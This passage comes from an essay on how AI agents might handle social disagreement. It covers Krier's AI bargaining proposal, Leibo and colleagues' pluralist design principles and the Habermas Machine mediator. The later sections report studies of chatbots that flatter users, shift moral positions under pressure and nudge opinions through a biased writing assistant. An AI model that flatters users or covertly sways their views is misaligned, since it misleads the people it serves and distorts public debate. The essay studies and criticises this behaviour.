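In another of Krier's examples, a diesel lorry's agent compares the cost of a detour with a "clean air fee" set by the agents of the people who live along its route. Suppose the lorry can take either of two streets, and one family with an asthmatic child lives on each. Each family would accept a year of fumes in return for 2% of its income. The fee is therefore $600 on the street where the family earns $30,000 and $6,000 on the street where the family earns $300,000. The lorry takes the poorer street, although neither child's health matters more than the other's. If both incomes rise tenfold, the fees become $6,000 and $60,000, and the lorry still takes the poorer street.

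Krier recognises the difficulty, and mentions a poor farmer who sells the right to pollute for a low price because he needs the cash. Who holds the right first also matters. If the law gives lorries the right to drive anywhere, the families must pay them to stay away, and the poorer family can afford to offer very little. People also tend to ask much more for giving up a right than they would have paid to get it, so the first holder can end up keeping it even when bargaining costs nothing.

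Better-off people could gain a further advantage by having better AI agents. A reader commenting on the essay on the Cosmos Institute website feared that someone with a more powerful agent could cheat the payment system and bribe whoever came to investigate. The reader added that AI agents might differ in intelligence far more than people do.

Krier expects good agents to become so cheap that everyone can have one, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But a negotiating agent, unlike a phone, is less useful when the other side has a better one. Until prices fall, Krier would have governments or charities pay for basic agents, as they pay for public defenders. People could receive vouchers, with generous help for health care and democratic decisions and none for arguments about parking. Or everyone could get an equal allowance of computing power to use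 as they liked. These measures would give the poorer family a competent negotiator but would not raise the fee the family would accept.

Krier also replies that ten thousand residents whose agents join forces instantly can bargain with a factory much more effectively than any of them could alone, and that agents could negotiate with equal votes instead of money when a decision concerns a community's values. Equal votes would protect the poorer street if the whole town decided where lorries may go.

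Somebody then has to decide which questions to settle by the market and which by a vote, and that choice may be the main dispute. Krier gives the character of a neighbourhood as an example of something to decide by equal votes, but then uses an ugly building to show how prices would settle the same kind of dispute. The developer would presumably prefer prices. Voting also means that a minority can again be outvoted, since most of a town might vote to send lorries past one unpopular family.

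Krier would let existing law set the starting rights and democratic politics change them. The state would still enforce contracts and forbid catastrophic acts such as releasing a pathogen, because nobody can put a price on those. Krier concedes that rulers may break their bargains, and hopes that public records and automated audits would discourage this. So the proposal depends on a working political system. It could settle many disputes about noise, traffic and building, but not the dispute about who should have which rights.

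Making bargaining easier may also cause problems. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to make it easier to search, negotiate and make contracts, but also to crowd markets and make prices harder to understand. They leave open whether people would be better off overall. Another reader of Krier's essay pointed out that effort can be a useful signal. When a job application took an evening to write, employers could tell that the applicant was serious, but now anyone can send hundreds. Similarly, a neighbour who comes to the door to complain about noise shows that it matters to them, and this signal is lost when the complaint is one of a thousand requests an agent sends that day.

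### Many local rules and overlapping authorities

Krier also co-wrote *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome…* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), which starts from how people already live together. The paper compares society to a patchwork quilt, an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought moral progress was more like sewing different pieces together than like seeing a deep truth more clearly.

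Leibo and colleagues reject what they call the *axiom of rational convergence*. According to this axiom, rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias or coercion would all arrive at the same correct beliefs, values or plans. They think much work on AI alignment assumes it, including Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. They call it an axiom because they think people can do without it, as mathematicians can drop Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and still get a consistent geometry.

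Leibo and colleagues have two main reasons for dropping the assumption that people will converge on values. Some disagreements seem to survive education, information and plenty of time to think, and anyone who tries to put a single correct set of values into practice may end up coercing the people who do not share it. They also decline to assume that people will converge on questions of fact, because communities differ in what they accept as evidence. Their argument does not need to go that far, since some factual disputes can be settled by testing. Engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will hold, for example, can drive loaded lorries onto it. Leibo and colleagues themselves separate disputes that better information might resolve from those that arise from incompatible values.

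On their account, societies stay together through habits and institutions such as courts, parliaments and traffic rules. People need not approve of these to go along with them. A litigant may accept a judge's ruling because the procedure was proper, and others obey out of self-interest, habit or fear of the police. Leibo and colleagues apply this to AI through four design principles, and the invented country's schools can show how each might work:

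1. *Contextual grounding*: a homework assistant should know which school it is in and whether the pupil is practising or sitting an exam.
2. *Community customisation*: a town that wants people to do the teaching could limit the assistant to giving hints, while the next town lets it teach whole lessons.
3. *Continual adaptation*: the assistant should keep learning from approval and complaints as the town's expectations change.
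4. *Polycentric governance*: parents, schools, the developer and the national regulator should each control some of the rules, so that nobody controls them all.

None of this requires the towns to agree about education, or implies that their disagreement is good. Leibo and colleagues treat disagreement as a lasting fact and want to keep it from becoming destructive conflict. They draw on Hampshire and on Mouffe's agonism, but their argument is practical, and it would give no reason for regret if people did come to agree one day. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a later paper whose contributors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, adopts the same four principles but writes of "promoting disagreement", which is a stronger aim.

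This approach has difficulty with communities whose rules are cruel. Leibo and colleagues cite the US government's enforcement of school desegregation after the Supreme Court's *Brown v. Board of Education* ruling as an example of coercion holding a society together. The local norms in that case were also unjust, and outsiders were right to override them. Leibo and colleagues accept that a society with many ways of life needs some common limits, such as the condemnation of war crimes, and say that people defend these for practical reasons rather than as timeless truths. Practical reasons may be enough when nearly everyone already condemns the act, but the Easterners cannot appeal to such a consensus about digital minds, because none exists yet.

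Great wealth could also weaken the arrangement. Leibo and colleagues expect groups to compromise partly because they depend on one another, and AI could end that dependence, as the critic on LessWrong feared. Leibo and colleagues rightly worry about any one group gaining overwhelming power, but the arrangement could also break down if groups no longer need one another.

### What AI does to disagreement

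All three arrangements depend on people knowing what they disagree about and being able to hear the other side. AI may make that easier or harder, and there is some evidence for both.

The best-known attempt to help is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the philosopher whose hope for reasoned agreement Mouffe rejects. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, described it in *Science* in 2024, after experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The AI drafted statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them, and presented the one with the best predicted ranking overall. The members criticised this statement, and the AI revised it.

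People preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, though the mediators were other participants rather than trained professionals. After the discussion, agreement within the groups had risen by about eight percentage points. The successful statements followed the majority view but also included the dissenters' criticisms.

These results are useful but modest. The participants were not passing a law and had nothing to lose, so the experiments show how people respond to a well-written compromise, but not whether they would keep to one that required them to give something up. The AI also did not check the participants' facts. A statement everyone can sign may leave out what they still dispute. Members of a group divided over abortion might all endorse better support for pregnant women without coming any closer to agreeing on the law.

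Ordinary chatbots have a different weakness in that they tend to agree with their users. In a 2025 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also ran experiments with about 1,600 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace.

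Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, explain why an AI that agrees with each user can look fair. If it agrees with a vegetarian about farming and then with a pig farmer, its answers together cover both views, but neither user has encountered an opposing one. Vishwarupe et al. trace this habit to training in which people rate the AI's answers, since people sometimes prefer a persuasive answer that agrees with them to a correct one that does not.

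Vishwarupe and colleagues tested whether two models would change position on contested moral questions, and why. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both moved towards the user's view, and their revisions scored poorly on whether they were based on reasons rather than pressure. The samples were small, at 198 and 100, and developers have since released much more capable models. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a good reason to change one's mind, and the researchers admit that people with different values may decide differently.

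An AI that leans the same way with everyone would instead make opinions more alike. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write a short text on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. They were more likely to argue for that side and to agree with it in a survey afterwards. Over a billion people now use AI, much of it from a few companies, so a slight lean could shift a country's opinion without anyone answering the arguments for the view that lost support.

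The flattery could also spoil Krier's bargains. An agent that has spent years telling a homeowner that the view is priceless and the developer is a crook will ask for too much, and the developer's agent may have flattered the developer in the same way. Vishwarupe and colleagues want an AI to admit the limits of any opinion it gives, point out when other reasonable people disagree, and change its position only for a reason it can state. Some homeowners would leave such an agent for one that kept telling them they were right.
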